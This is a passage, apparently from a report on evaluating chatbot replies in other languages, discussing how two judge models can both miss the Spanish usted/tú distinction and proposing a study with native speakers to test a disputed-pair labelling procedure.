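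The procedure would fail for the shop's replies A and B if neither judge model distinguishes *usted* from *tú*. Both models would label the pair a tie, so a native speaker would check it only by chance. Purpose-written pairs like those above are a better way to find distinctions that both models miss.

None of the studies discussed tests this procedure as a whole. Researchers could test it by giving native speakers the same number of hours to label either disputed pairs or random ones, then comparing their labels with those of several other speakers. The benefit would depend on how often the two judges make the same mistakes, and these shared mistakes may be more common in low-resource languages.
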